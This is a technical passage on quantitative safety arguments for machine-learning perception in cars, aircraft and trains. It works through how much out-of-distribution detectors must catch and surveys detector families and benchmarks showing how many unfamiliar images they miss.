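A GPS check tests whether the car is in Germany, a question with a known correct answer. Engineers can estimate how often the receiver gets this wrong and, from fleet records, how often cars cross the border. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) also uses location as its example of a scope check, and describes a related method for estimating the probability that a model is operating out of scope.

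The GPS figure still relies on judgement, since someone has to estimate that half of the out-of-scope cases are abroad. What makes it defensible is the treatment of the other half. If out-of-scope inputs fall into categories with shares $w_k$ and detection rates $d_k$, the overall rate is

$$d = \sum_k w_k d_k$$

and Kläs and colleagues in effect enter zero for every category without a justified rate. A redesigned sign gets no credit, although a learned detector might well flag it. An error in the estimated shares does little harm in this example. If only 30% of the out-of-scope cases were abroad, the allowed failure rate would be 0.0024 instead of 0.0025.

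### When detection has to carry the argument

Suppose the target is still 0.002, but 1% of inputs are out of scope ($q$ = 0.01). The model's in-scope failure rate is half the target ($p$ = 0.001), and there is no monitor for in-scope failures ($s$ = 0).

Out of a million inputs, 990,000 are in scope and the model fails on 990 of them. The target allows 2,000 unflagged failures, which leaves room for 1,010 among the 10,000 out-of-scope inputs. The detector can therefore miss at most 10.1% of those, and $d$ must be about 0.90. Rearranging the bound gives the general rule, with $T$ as the target:

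$$d \ge 1 - \frac{T - p(1-q)(1-s)}{q}$$

With a detection rate of 0.5, the detector would miss 5,000 out-of-scope inputs. Together with the 990 in-scope failures, that makes 5,990 per million, or about 0.006, which is three times the target. The GPS check from the stop-sign example has almost exactly this detection rate, so it would be inadequate here even though it was a useful addition there.

Crediting only the categories with a justified detection rate also becomes much harder. Even with perfect detection of every known category, the remaining categories would have to make up no more than about 10% of out-of-scope inputs. To show this, the developer would need a nearly complete account of what the system will meet outside its tested conditions, and the detection claim was attractive because no such account existed.

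Halving the model's in-scope failure rate to 0.0005 lowers the required detection rate only from 0.90 to 0.85, and a model that never failed in scope would still need a detector that catches 80% of out-of-scope inputs. A monitor that flags 30% of in-scope failures lowers the required detection rate from 0.90 to 0.87.

With a worse model, however, the requirement soon becomes impossible to meet. At a failure rate of 0.0015, the detector has to catch 95% of out-of-scope inputs. Slightly above 0.002, in-scope failures alone exceed the target, so even catching every out-of-scope input would not be enough. Guérin and colleagues simulated a detector that separated in-distribution from out-of-distribution images without mistakes, and in most of their experiments it still missed more than 7% of the model's errors.

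Experimental results show why it is difficult to settle on one value for $d$. Dario and colleagues built an out-of-distribution monitor that measures four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and flags the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training data. The monitor flagged every image with medium or severe defocus blur, but only 19% of images with medium frosted blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass. It also flagged 19% of the undegraded test images, so the frosting made practically no difference to the flagging rate, although it nearly doubled the model's error rate.

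In the worked example, a detection rate of 100% gives a bound of about 0.001, half the target, and a rate of 19% gives about 0.009, more than four times the target. The two rates are for the same detector on two kinds of blur. To average the rates, a developer would need to know how often each kind occurs in service.

### How much depends on the share of inputs out of scope

The required detection rate is very sensitive to $q$. The table below holds the target at 0.002, the failure rate in scope at 0.001 and $s$ at zero. The last column shows what happens if the developer assumed that $q$ is 0.01 and built a detector with a detection rate of 0.90, but the true value of $q$ is different.

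| True share of inputs out of scope | Detection rate needed | Bound with a detection rate of 0.90 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.0011 |
| 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.0012 |
| 0.005 | 0.80 | 0.0015 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.0020 |
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.0060 |

If 0.1% of inputs are out of scope, the system meets its target without a detector, but if 1% are, the detector has to catch 90% of them. An expert who is unsure of $q$ by a factor of ten therefore cannot tell the developer whether the safety case needs a detector. If the true share is 5%, a detector that catches 90% of out-of-scope inputs leaves the system as unsafe as one that catches 50% would at a share of 1%.

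Kläs and colleagues say that statistics alone usually cannot provide this number. In their example, they estimate it from fleet data on where the cars have been, recorded images and the rate at which traffic signs have changed in the past, together with expert opinion. They ask the experts to be pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence level. This is reasonable, but it is difficult to say how pessimistic a person must be to match a confidence of 0.9999. The confidence interval for the failure rate comes from counting failures in a sample, whereas the confidence in $q$ depends on the experts judging how far to trust their own estimate.

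They also let $q$ grow over time, as new signs, buildings and types of road user appear, so a safety case of this kind expires. In the worked example, the margin is so small that almost any growth in $q$ would require a better detector or a new test set that covers the new conditions.

Reviewing alarms in service gives only the product of $q$ and $d$, which is not enough to calculate the bound. Suppose engineers review the alarms from the worked example and find that 0.5% of all inputs were out of scope and flagged. If the detector caught 90% of the out-of-scope inputs, the bound is about 0.0016 and the system meets its target. If it caught only half, there were more out-of-scope inputs and the bound is about 0.006. To distinguish between these cases, the engineers would have to examine inputs that raised no alarm.

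### How later arguments reach their targets

Most quantitative safety arguments published since 2022 have reached their targets without assigning a detection rate to a learned detector. One way to do this is to restrict when the model is used. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) set a target of 0.0001 failures per approach for a model that finds the runway in camera images. For illustration, they stopped their estimation method early and obtained a failure rate of 0.0058, 58 times the target. They suggest improving the model or switching it on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it meets the target.

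They also train the model on every runway the aircraft is expected to use, which makes an unfamiliar runway less likely. All of these measures reduce $p$ or $q$. Their system has a health monitor that checks the model's confidence and whether the runway corners are geometrically plausible, but they don't assign it a number in the calculation.

Another option is to exclude some of the difficult inputs by assumption. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The system must not miss a sign in more than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The camera provides twelve images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. Pai calculates that the network can miss the sign in up to 10% of individual images and still meet this requirement.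 The calculation assumes that nothing in view could be mistaken for the sign, and that misses in successive images are independent.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs. A network that doesn't recognise a sign half covered in snow will probably miss it in all twelve images. If this happened with one sign in a thousand, the system would fail at least five times as often as the target allows, however well it did on ordinary signs. According to Pai, the developer needs 26,393 independent samples from a representative distribution to verify the miss rate, for one choice of tolerances. This figure is useful for $p$, but not for conditions that the distribution leaves out.

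Railway engineers have relied on redundancy instead. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) aim for less than one missed obstacle per ten million hours for driverless freight trains. Each detection module has two channels and reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. One channel uses a neural network, and the other preferably uses conventional image processing. They calculate that a system with three such modules would meet the target.

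The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently, which the paper proposes to check with a statistical test. The paper also proposes searching for unfamiliar obstacles before the train enters service. Testers draw pictures from a large database of obstacles until they have covered every class that the network recognises. If many of the pictures fit no class, the developers retrain the network. This search can reveal only obstacles that are in the database.

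*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that reads airport signs with two differently designed networks, trained on images from different flight simulators. A monitor suppresses the output if the networks disagree about the type of sign, or if the boxes they draw around it overlap too little. The team set the overlap threshold so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time. This limits how often the monitor interrupts the system, but does not show what share of wrong outputs the monitor catches.

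SMIRK (2022) is an exception because it cannot meet its limit on false positives without the autoencoder. Borg and colleagues could measure the autoencoder's contribution because the requirement concerned objects from the simulator's catalogue, which they could place on the road as often as they liked.

*Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (2023) proposes that developers avoid estimating $d$ by showing that the model's error rate is low enough on the inputs the detector accepts, whatever the detector does with the rest. This is closer to what a safety case needs, because only accepted inputs can cause an unflagged failure.

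But choosing the test data raises the same difficulty. In the worked example with a detection rate of 0.90, the model's error rate on accepted inputs is about 0.2%. Half of these errors come from out-of-scope inputs that the detector missed, which make up one in a thousand accepted inputs. A test set of familiar images would contain none of these inputs, so the developer would measure an error rate of 0.1%.

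## How detectors decide that an input is unfamiliar

The worked example needed a detector that catches 90% of the inputs that testing did not cover. Whether a detector can do so depends on what it measures, because it accepts any input that looks ordinary by that measure. The step after the measurement is nearly always the same. The detector gives each input $x$ a score $u(x)$ and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$:

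$$\text{alarm if } u(x) \ge \lambda$$

In this notation, a high score means an unfamiliar input. Many researchers, including Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, instead give high scores to familiar inputs.

Developers set the threshold using familiar data. For example, a developer with 1,000 held-out familiar images can sort them by score and put the threshold at the 50th highest, which gives a false alarm rate of 5%.

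Moving the threshold trades misses against false alarms. Suppose the scores of familiar and novel inputs follow bell curves with means of 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then about 0.92, which would be a respectable result in a research paper.

| False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---:|---:|
| 24% | 10% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 86% |

This detector has to flag about a quarter of familiar inputs to catch 90% of novel ones. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it misses most novel inputs and still raises 36 false alarms an hour when processing ten images per second. Improving both the detection rate and the false alarm rate at once requires a better score.

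Henriksson presents the trade-off as a risk-coverage curve, which plots the model's error on accepted inputs against the share of inputs accepted as the threshold varies. Safety engineers can use the curve to look for a point that meets their requirement.

### Scores from the classifier's output

Ferreira and colleagues sort monitors outside the model by whether they examine its input, its internal representation or its output. The output is the easiest to use. A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1. The maximum softmax probability detector gives a high score when even the likeliest class has a low probability:

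$$u(x) = 1 - \max_k \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The energy score uses the same logits but keeps their overall size, which softmax divides out:

$$u(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{f_j}$$

Here are both scores for three invented images and a classifier with three classes (pedestrian, cyclist and car):

| Image | Logits | Softmax score | Energy score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Clearly visible pedestrian | 6, 1, 1 | 0.01 | −6.0 |
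| Person pushing a bicycle | 3, 3, 0 | 0.51 | −3.7 |
| Unfamiliar object | 2, −3, −3 | 0.01 | −2.0 |

The softmax score is the same for the pedestrian and the unfamiliar object because the gaps between logits are the same for both. It is highest for the person with the bicycle, who is ambiguous but familiar. The energy score correctly ranks the unfamiliar object last because that object's logits are all low.

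Neither score can detect an unfamiliar object that produces the same logits as a familiar one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this happens. Training a classifier on cars and trucks rewards only the features that separate cars from trucks. If a dog shares some of the truck features, the classifier labels it a truck with high confidence. The scores measure uncertainty about which known label applies, and that uncertainty can be low even when none of them does.

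The team tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. Detectors that use logits missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average. Detectors did worse with a language model that classifies pairs of sentences. The model classified 96% of familiar pairs correctly, but the detectors missed over 95% of the pairs from one unfamiliar collection and over 92% from another. A detector that flagged 5% of all inputs at random would miss 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

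Developers sometimes add unfamiliar examples to the training data and either label them as an extra "other" class or train the classifier to be uncertain about them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. The network recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Training another classifier to be uncertain about a broad set of outliers improved detection on most of their tests of new classes, but lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes, which a braking system ought to handle.

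### Distances and boxes in the network's features

The layer before the logits represents each image as a long list of numbers, called features. Detectors can compare a new image's features with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance does this by class:

$$u(x) = \min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and the class average is (0, 0). An image at (3, 0) scores 9/4, or 2.25. An image at (0, 2) is closer to the average in ordinary distance but scores 4/0.25, or 16, because training images vary much less in that direction.

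The nearest-neighbour score is simpler. It is the distance from the new image's features to those of the $k$-th closest training image:

$$u(x) = \lVert e(x) - e(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

If the closest training images are at distances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the score for $k = 3$ is 0.9. This method doesn't assume that each class forms a single rounded cluster, but it has to store and search the training features.

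Neither distance can detect a difference that the features don't capture. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs.

They also estimated how much a better distance measure could improve detection. For several networks, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do, and it still misclassified some of them. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a non-linear method might separate more of the images. Still, a detector without any unfamiliar examples is unlikely to do better. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by over ten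 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them in advance.

A box monitor replaces distance with limits. It records the smallest value $m_i$ and the largest value $M_i$ of each feature over the training data, and raises an alarm if any feature of a new input falls outside its range:

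$$\text{alarm if } e_i(x) \notin [m_i, M_i] \text{ for some } i$$

The check is fast and never flags the data used to build the box, but a single box can contain a lot of empty space. If the training features are (1, 1), (2, 2), (8, 8) and (9, 9), the box runs from 1 to 9 in both directions, and the monitor accepts (2, 9), which resembles none of them. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling therefore proposed a union of several boxes in *Outside the Box* (2019). With one box around the first two points and another around the last two, the monitor flags (2, 9). It still accepts any unfamiliar input that falls inside one of the smaller boxes.

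Boxes have an advantage in a safety case because engineers can try to prove that the later layers never produce a specified unsafe output for any features inside the box, and then use the monitor to check at runtime that the features stay there (*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, 2023). Because the proof concerns only the output, it can rule out a steering command beyond a set limit, for example, but it can't establish that a road is clear.

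Dario and colleagues built their monitor's boxes from the features of runways that their model had detected correctly. On undegraded test images, the monitor flagged 20% of the images the model got wrong and 8% of those it got right. Under the heaviest noise, it flagged only about 6% of the model's errors. The monitor works on the features of detected runways, so it may have nothing to check when the model misses a runway. SMIRK's autoencoder has the same limitation when a pedestrian is missed.

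### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder, the type of detector used in SMIRK, compresses an input and rebuilds it. With $\hat{x}$ as the rebuilt version and $d$ as the number of values in the input, the score is the mean squared difference:

$$u(x) = \frac{1}{d} \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

*An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) gives a typical demonstration, in which an autoencoder trained on 60,000 handwritten digits fails to rebuild a picture of a shoe. The method relies on the autoencoder rebuilding familiar inputs better than unfamiliar ones, but training does not guarantee this.

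A detector that flags inputs an autoencoder rebuilds poorly can miss inputs that are far from the training data. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, and the training data are pairs such as (0.2, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.7), with both numbers equal and between 0 and 1. A linear autoencoder can compress each pair to one number, its position along the diagonal, and rebuild the pair perfectly. It rebuilds (1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.25, so the detector can flag that pair. But it rebuilds (100, 100) perfectly, so the detector misses that pair even though it is far from the training data.

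*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows, through experiments on tabular data and real images, that non-linear autoencoders can fail in the same way. An autoencoder therefore misses any input that its compression preserves, however far that input is from the training data. More capacity can make this worse, because an autoencoder that has learned to copy every input detects nothing.

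### Density models and their failure

Density models seem to offer the most principled score. They learn a probability density $p(x)$ from the training data, so unfamiliar inputs should get low values. Researchers often report the score in bits per dimension, where $d$ is again the number of values in the input:

$$u(x) = -\frac{1}{d} \log_2 p(x)$$

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that the scores can come out backwards. They trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. A lower score means that the model rates the images as more familiar:

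| Images | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---:|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, held-out images | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |
| Images of a single colour | 0.589 |

Each photograph contains 3,072 values, so the gap between the held-out photographs and the house numbers comes to about 3,300 bits per image. A detector using this score would rate the house numbers as more familiar than the model's own training photographs. Two other types of density model had the same fault, and averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give the photographs of animals and vehicles a higher density than the house numbers.

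Nalisnick and colleagues argue that this happens because the house numbers "sit inside" the other collection, meaning that their pixel values have about the same average but vary less. The same thing happens if the training values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the foreign values have the same mean but a variance of 0.01. The foreign values all fall near the peak of the training curve, where the density is highest, so their average log density under that curve is −0.92, compared with −1.42 for the training values. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the difference adds up to about 1,500.

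In this example the model of the training data is exactly right, so better modelling would not help. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, accordingly list the belief that density should be lower on unfamiliar data as one of the falsehoods. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, express the problem as a formula. If $q$ is the distribution of the test data, then

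$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - H(q)$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ measures how badly the model fits the test data, and the entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied those data are. A poor fit lowers the average log density, but low variety raises it. In the bell-curve example, the poor fit lowers the foreign values' average log density by 1.81, while their lower entropy raises it by 2.30 relative to the training values.

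Comparing the likelihoods from two density models solves part of the problem, because the entropy term cancels out on average. Zhang and Wischik argue that this likelihood ratio is the principled method, not just a fix. But the second model has to represent the unfamiliar data, so the developer must decide what that data is.

Other explanations concern what the models learn. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work showed Glow-type models concentrate on fine local detail and correlations between neighbouring pixels, which unrelated images can share. The paper also explains why a model trained on photographs never generates house numbers even though it gives them a high density. A high-density region can contain almost no probability if it is narrow enough, just as a spike 100 units high and 0.0001 wide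 has an area of only 0.01. Simple images tend to occupy such regions. The paper's detector therefore accepts an input only if the density is high and the region around it is wide, and it matched or beat the best detectors built on the same models.

*Resultant* (2024) still describes the fundamental reasons for the failure as unresolved. Li and colleagues found that a density model of image features got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images as they deliberately made it fit the familiar data less well.

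In a car, a detector that relies on density alone is most likely to miss unfamiliar scenes with little contrast or detail. Nalisnick and colleagues raised an image's density by moving its pixel values towards mid-grey. Fog has a similar effect on a camera image, so the detector may score a foggy road as more familiar than a clear one.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

A developer can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, then measure how much their answers differ. If $p_m$ is the set of class probabilities from network $m$, and $H$ is the entropy, the score for $M$ networks is

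$$u(x) = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

Suppose two networks each give a 50% probability to "pedestrian" and 50% to "cyclist". Their average has an entropy of 1 bit, and each network's output also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the score, which is the difference, is 0. Both outputs indicate that the image is ambiguous. If one network instead gives 100% to "pedestrian" and the other gives 100% to "cyclist", the average is the same but each output has an entropy of 0, so the score is 1 bit. An ensemble can therefore distinguish ambiguity from disagreement between networks, which a single softmax score can't do.

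An ensemble misses any input on which its members make the same mistake, which can easily happen when they share an architecture and training data. A more fundamental problem, according to Li and colleagues, is that more training data makes the members more alike, so the score falls even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their demonstration, detection became worse as the training set grew, with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks as the familiar classes. However, the demonstration varied only a single linear layer, which a large data set determines almost completely. Full networks can differ more away from the training data, so the effect may be weaker for them.

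### Detectors built on vision-language models

Some newer detectors use a model trained on very large collections of images and captions, such as CLIP. These models represent images and text in the same space, so that an image lies close to a caption that describes it. A detector can therefore work from a list of class names without any training images. It compares the image with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a pedestrian", and applies softmax to the similarities $s_k$:

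$$u(x) = 1 - \max_k \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the formula emphasises small differences in similarity. With $\tau = 0.05$, an image whose similarities to three captions are 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20 scores 0.25. An image with similarities of 0.21, 0.20 and 0.20 scores 0.62, because no caption stands out.

*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) cites work on this kind of concept matching and on two refinements, learned captions and negative captions. Negative captions describe things outside the known classes. They help most with objects that somebody thought to describe, so the detection claim again depends partly on a list of anticipated objects, which it was meant to avoid. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that large language models detect unfamiliar text well without further training, and describes a method that uses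 their general knowledge to detect unfamiliar images.

Concept matching shares a weakness with the softmax detector. It gives a low score to an unfamiliar object that resembles one caption much more than the others. A life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus would probably match "pedestrian". The score also isn't directly based on the monitored model's training data. CLIP may easily match a reflective jacket to "pedestrian" when the braking network's training data included no such jackets, so the detector would raise no alarm even though the network might fail.

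### Rules and image properties in the air-taxi tests

Unlike these detectors, a check of the operational design domain uses a sensor to measure whether the system is within a limit that engineers have written down. Dario and colleagues note that such rules can be verified and certified. The measurement can still be wrong. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that assumes Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit, but engineers have established methods for finding ordinary faults like this. The rules cannot detect a hazard that occurs while every measured quantity is within its limits.

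The German Aerospace Center combined rules with learned limits in a monitor for air taxis, small aircraft intended to carry passengers within cities. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe the design and its flight tests. A neural network searches camera images for people on the landing site, and the aircraft must not land if anyone is there. Four sub-monitors check the conditions under which the network is supposed to work:

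| Sub-monitor | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Height above ground | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −10° to +10° |
| Position | Inside one of four overlapping zones, depending on the phase of the mission |

The team based the limits on the available training data and on engineering judgement. Each limit applies to something that affects the network's input. For example, people look smaller from higher up, and speed can blur the image. To calculate height above ground, the software subtracts the terrain height on a stored map from the altitude given by satellite positioning.

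Another monitor examines the image itself. After interviewing experts on perception, the team chose four properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightness is the average grey level, and saturation is the average strength of colour. Entropy stands in for contrast:

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p(i) \log_2 p(i)$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of pixels with grey level $i$, and dividing the entropy by its maximum of 8 bits puts it on the scale from 0 to 1. An image with half its pixels at one grey level and half at another has an entropy of 1 bit, which is 0.125 on this scale. The last property is the share of pixels that lie on an edge, as detected by a filter that responds to abrupt changes in brightness.

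The team fitted a curve to each property's distribution in the training images and set limits where the training data became too sparse. The monitor can flag an image if any one property is outside its limits, or it can combine all four in a Mahalanobis distance, which also catches unusual combinations of ordinary values. A "safety switch" treats the network's output as trustworthy only if neither the rules nor the image monitor raises an alarm.

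In October 2022 the team made twelve flights with a six-rotor drone, using mannequins in place of people, and recorded 6,993 images. Some flights deliberately broke the limits, with heights of 10 and 80 m, a speed of 15 m/s, or the camera tilted by 45°. The team then labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand. Precision is the share of the network's detections that were correct, and recall is the share of mannequins that it found:

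| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| All labelled images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Images within the limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The limits clearly excluded conditions in which the network did badly. Within the limits, the network still missed 13% of the mannequins, and the rules could not flag those misses.

The benefit is not always so clear. When Dario and colleagues checked aircraft position and attitude against the permitted approach path, the check flagged 23% of the images their model got wrong and 20% of those it got right. The drone flights went far outside their limits, and the runway images may have been closer to their own limits, which could explain why the check helped less.

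On the last drone flight, the team covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape to imitate a sensor fault. The planned height, speed and camera angle were permitted, so only the image monitor could detect the problem. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge value was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 in the clear images used for comparison. Any threshold between those values would have separated the two sets of images. Torens and colleagues conclude that detecting blur this way might be feasible.

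That caution is justified, because the test covered one kind of blur at one strength. The runway monitor that Dario and colleagues built on the same four properties hardly reacted to medium frosted blur. Their results also show that limits set on training images may not determine the false alarm rate in use. If each property's limits exclude 1% of training images at each end, the four together should flag at most about 8% of similar images. The monitor flagged 19% of the undegraded test images. All of these showed runways absent from the training data, and some were outside the operational design domain.

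The German monitor is not yet connected to the autopilot. The pilot sees a warning light and a count of recent alarms, can always view the camera image, and remains the fallback.

### Which detectors lead in 2025 and 2026

No family of detectors performs best in every setting. The broadest recent comparison comes from Krumpl and colleagues, who tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the image classifier ResNet-50, all trained on the same images but with different methods. SCALE, which adjusts the network's features and then typically applies the energy score, had the best average rank, at 5.15. GRAM, a 2020 method that compares statistics of the features at many layers with those of the training images, came second at 6.54. Maximum softmax probability was among the lower-ranked methods.

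SCALE had the best average rank, but that rank was only about fifth. It did very well on the classifier with standard training, on which researchers usually develop such methods, but often ranked lower when the training differed. The pairing of detector and classifier explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the choice of either one alone. Detection improved with classifier accuracy up to that of the standard classifier (76%) and then declined slightly.

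For classifiers trained with modern methods, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours and GRAM, because their results are steadier. They tuned the adjustable detectors on a validation set that included unfamiliar images, so a developer without such images may get worse results from those detectors.

The best detector also depends on what the safety case requires. On familiar images, GRAM was no better than chance at separating the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.50. Maximum softmax probability reached 0.85 on the same task, although it ranked lower at detecting unfamiliar images.

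Large pretrained models are the strongest option if the hardware can run them. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several without further training. Nearest-neighbour distance in the features of DINOv2, a model trained only on images, beat the alternatives, including three versions of CLIP, by a large margin. Unlike concept matching, this method can use the monitored model's own training images as the reference.

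The unfamiliar images in that comparison came from collections of plants, animals, scenes and textures. Li and colleagues tested the largest DINOv2 model on a harder set of new object classes. Even their linear classifier, which was trained with examples of the unfamiliar images, had an AUROC below 95%, and the best practical detector scored lower.

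## Testing detectors on inputs close to the training data

A new kind of input that resembles the training data can mislead the detector for the same reason that it misleads the model. Suppose a country introduces a road sign that looks like an ordinary speed limit but has a small lorry symbol under the number. A sign-recognition model trained before the change will probably report that the limit applies to cars. The model's features for the new sign will also be close to those for the familiar one, so a detector that uses the same features will probably not flag it. Like the rare European sign that Hodge and colleagues describe, the new sign is inside the operational design domain. Thick smoke or a covered lens, by contrast, changes the whole image, and engineers often have other ways to detect these conditions.

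Many new inputs that resemble the training data are harmless. A self-driving car can treat a new model of van like any other van, so failing to flag it does no harm. A miss is dangerous when an object looks familiar but requires a different response. Detector benchmarks don't record the correct response to each input, so their miss rates measure how often a detector overlooks something new, but not how often someone would be hurt as a result.

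### How researchers build near and far test sets

Most large tests start from ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers train a classifier on these classes, then test the detector on photographs of other things.

Papers differ on which inputs count as near the training data. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues later extended, defines near sets as differing from the training data only in content, and far sets as also differing obviously in appearance. By that rule, small pictures of clothing are near to handwritten digits because the backgrounds are alike. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues put photographs of plants and a varied collection called OpenImage-O in the far group because detectors did well on them, but *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with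 CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, lists both as near. The same detector can therefore get a different average score for "near novelty" depending on which grouping is used.

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, proposed a definition of closeness that doesn't depend on how detectors perform. It uses ImageNet's class tree, in which an elephant is a mammal and a mammal is a vertebrate. For each candidate new class, they added up the steps through the tree to all 1,000 training classes, then used the totals to pick an easy set and a hard set of 1,000 classes each for the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB). The total is a rough guide to closeness, because a class can be almost identical to one training class and far from the other 999.

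The team could define difficulty more precisely for birds, because each image came with labels for 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast colour. Hard species share more attributes with a species in the training data than easy species do. A detector that used the largest logit had an AUROC of 0.88 on the easy species and 0.79 on the hard ones. Adding many more new classes at random barely affected the ImageNet results, so the similarity of new classes to the training classes matters much more than their number.

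Three later test sets involved much more checking by hand:

- NINCO, from *In or Out?*, contains 5,879 images in 64 classes. The researchers inspected every image themselves to make sure that it showed nothing from the 1,000 familiar classes.
- ImageNet-OOD contains 31,807 images in 637 classes. They come from the same source as the familiar images, so they differ little in style. The set leaves out all living things, because the class tree handles them inconsistently.
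- Fi-ImageNet-1k contains 655 images that were in ImageNet's own validation set under a wrong label.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) builds its test set from 2,597 ImageNet-1k validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any class. Two annotators judged each image separately, using an AI-written description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar familiar classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They kept an image only if they could name the object and it belonged to none of the 1,000 classes. One image they kept shows a Denison barb, a fish that someone had labelled as an electric ray. Because people had once accepted all these images as members of familiar classes, they are about as close to the training data as novel inputs can be.

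### What current detectors miss

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers with 21 detectors each, at thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. The false alarm rate was therefore 5%, counting every alarm on a familiar image as false. The table gives results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers:

| Test set | AUROC | Missed per 1,000 novel images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plants | 0.998 | 12 |
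| OpenImage-O | 0.988 | 58 |
| NINCO | 0.967 | 169 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 0.962 | 188 |
| SSB, hard set | 0.927 | 331 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 0.842 | 650 |

Random flagging would miss 950. No classifier did much better on the last set, where the lowest miss rate was 64.4%, from a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because each is for the detector that did best on that test set. A developer has to choose a detector before knowing what inputs it will receive.

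On NINCO, a high AUROC of 0.967 still came with a miss rate of 17%. Miss rates can also differ widely between sets with almost the same AUROC. The best AUROC on another set of new ImageNet classes was 0.833, slightly lower than on Fi-ImageNet-1k, yet the miss rate was 48%, compared with 65% there.

Averages over a test set hide even larger differences between classes. The best detector in *In or Out?* missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often mistook for sea lions. Most people would also have trouble telling those animals apart, but the detector also missed 84% of doughnuts, which the classifier confused with bagels, and 73% of chicken quesadillas, which it confused with burritos.

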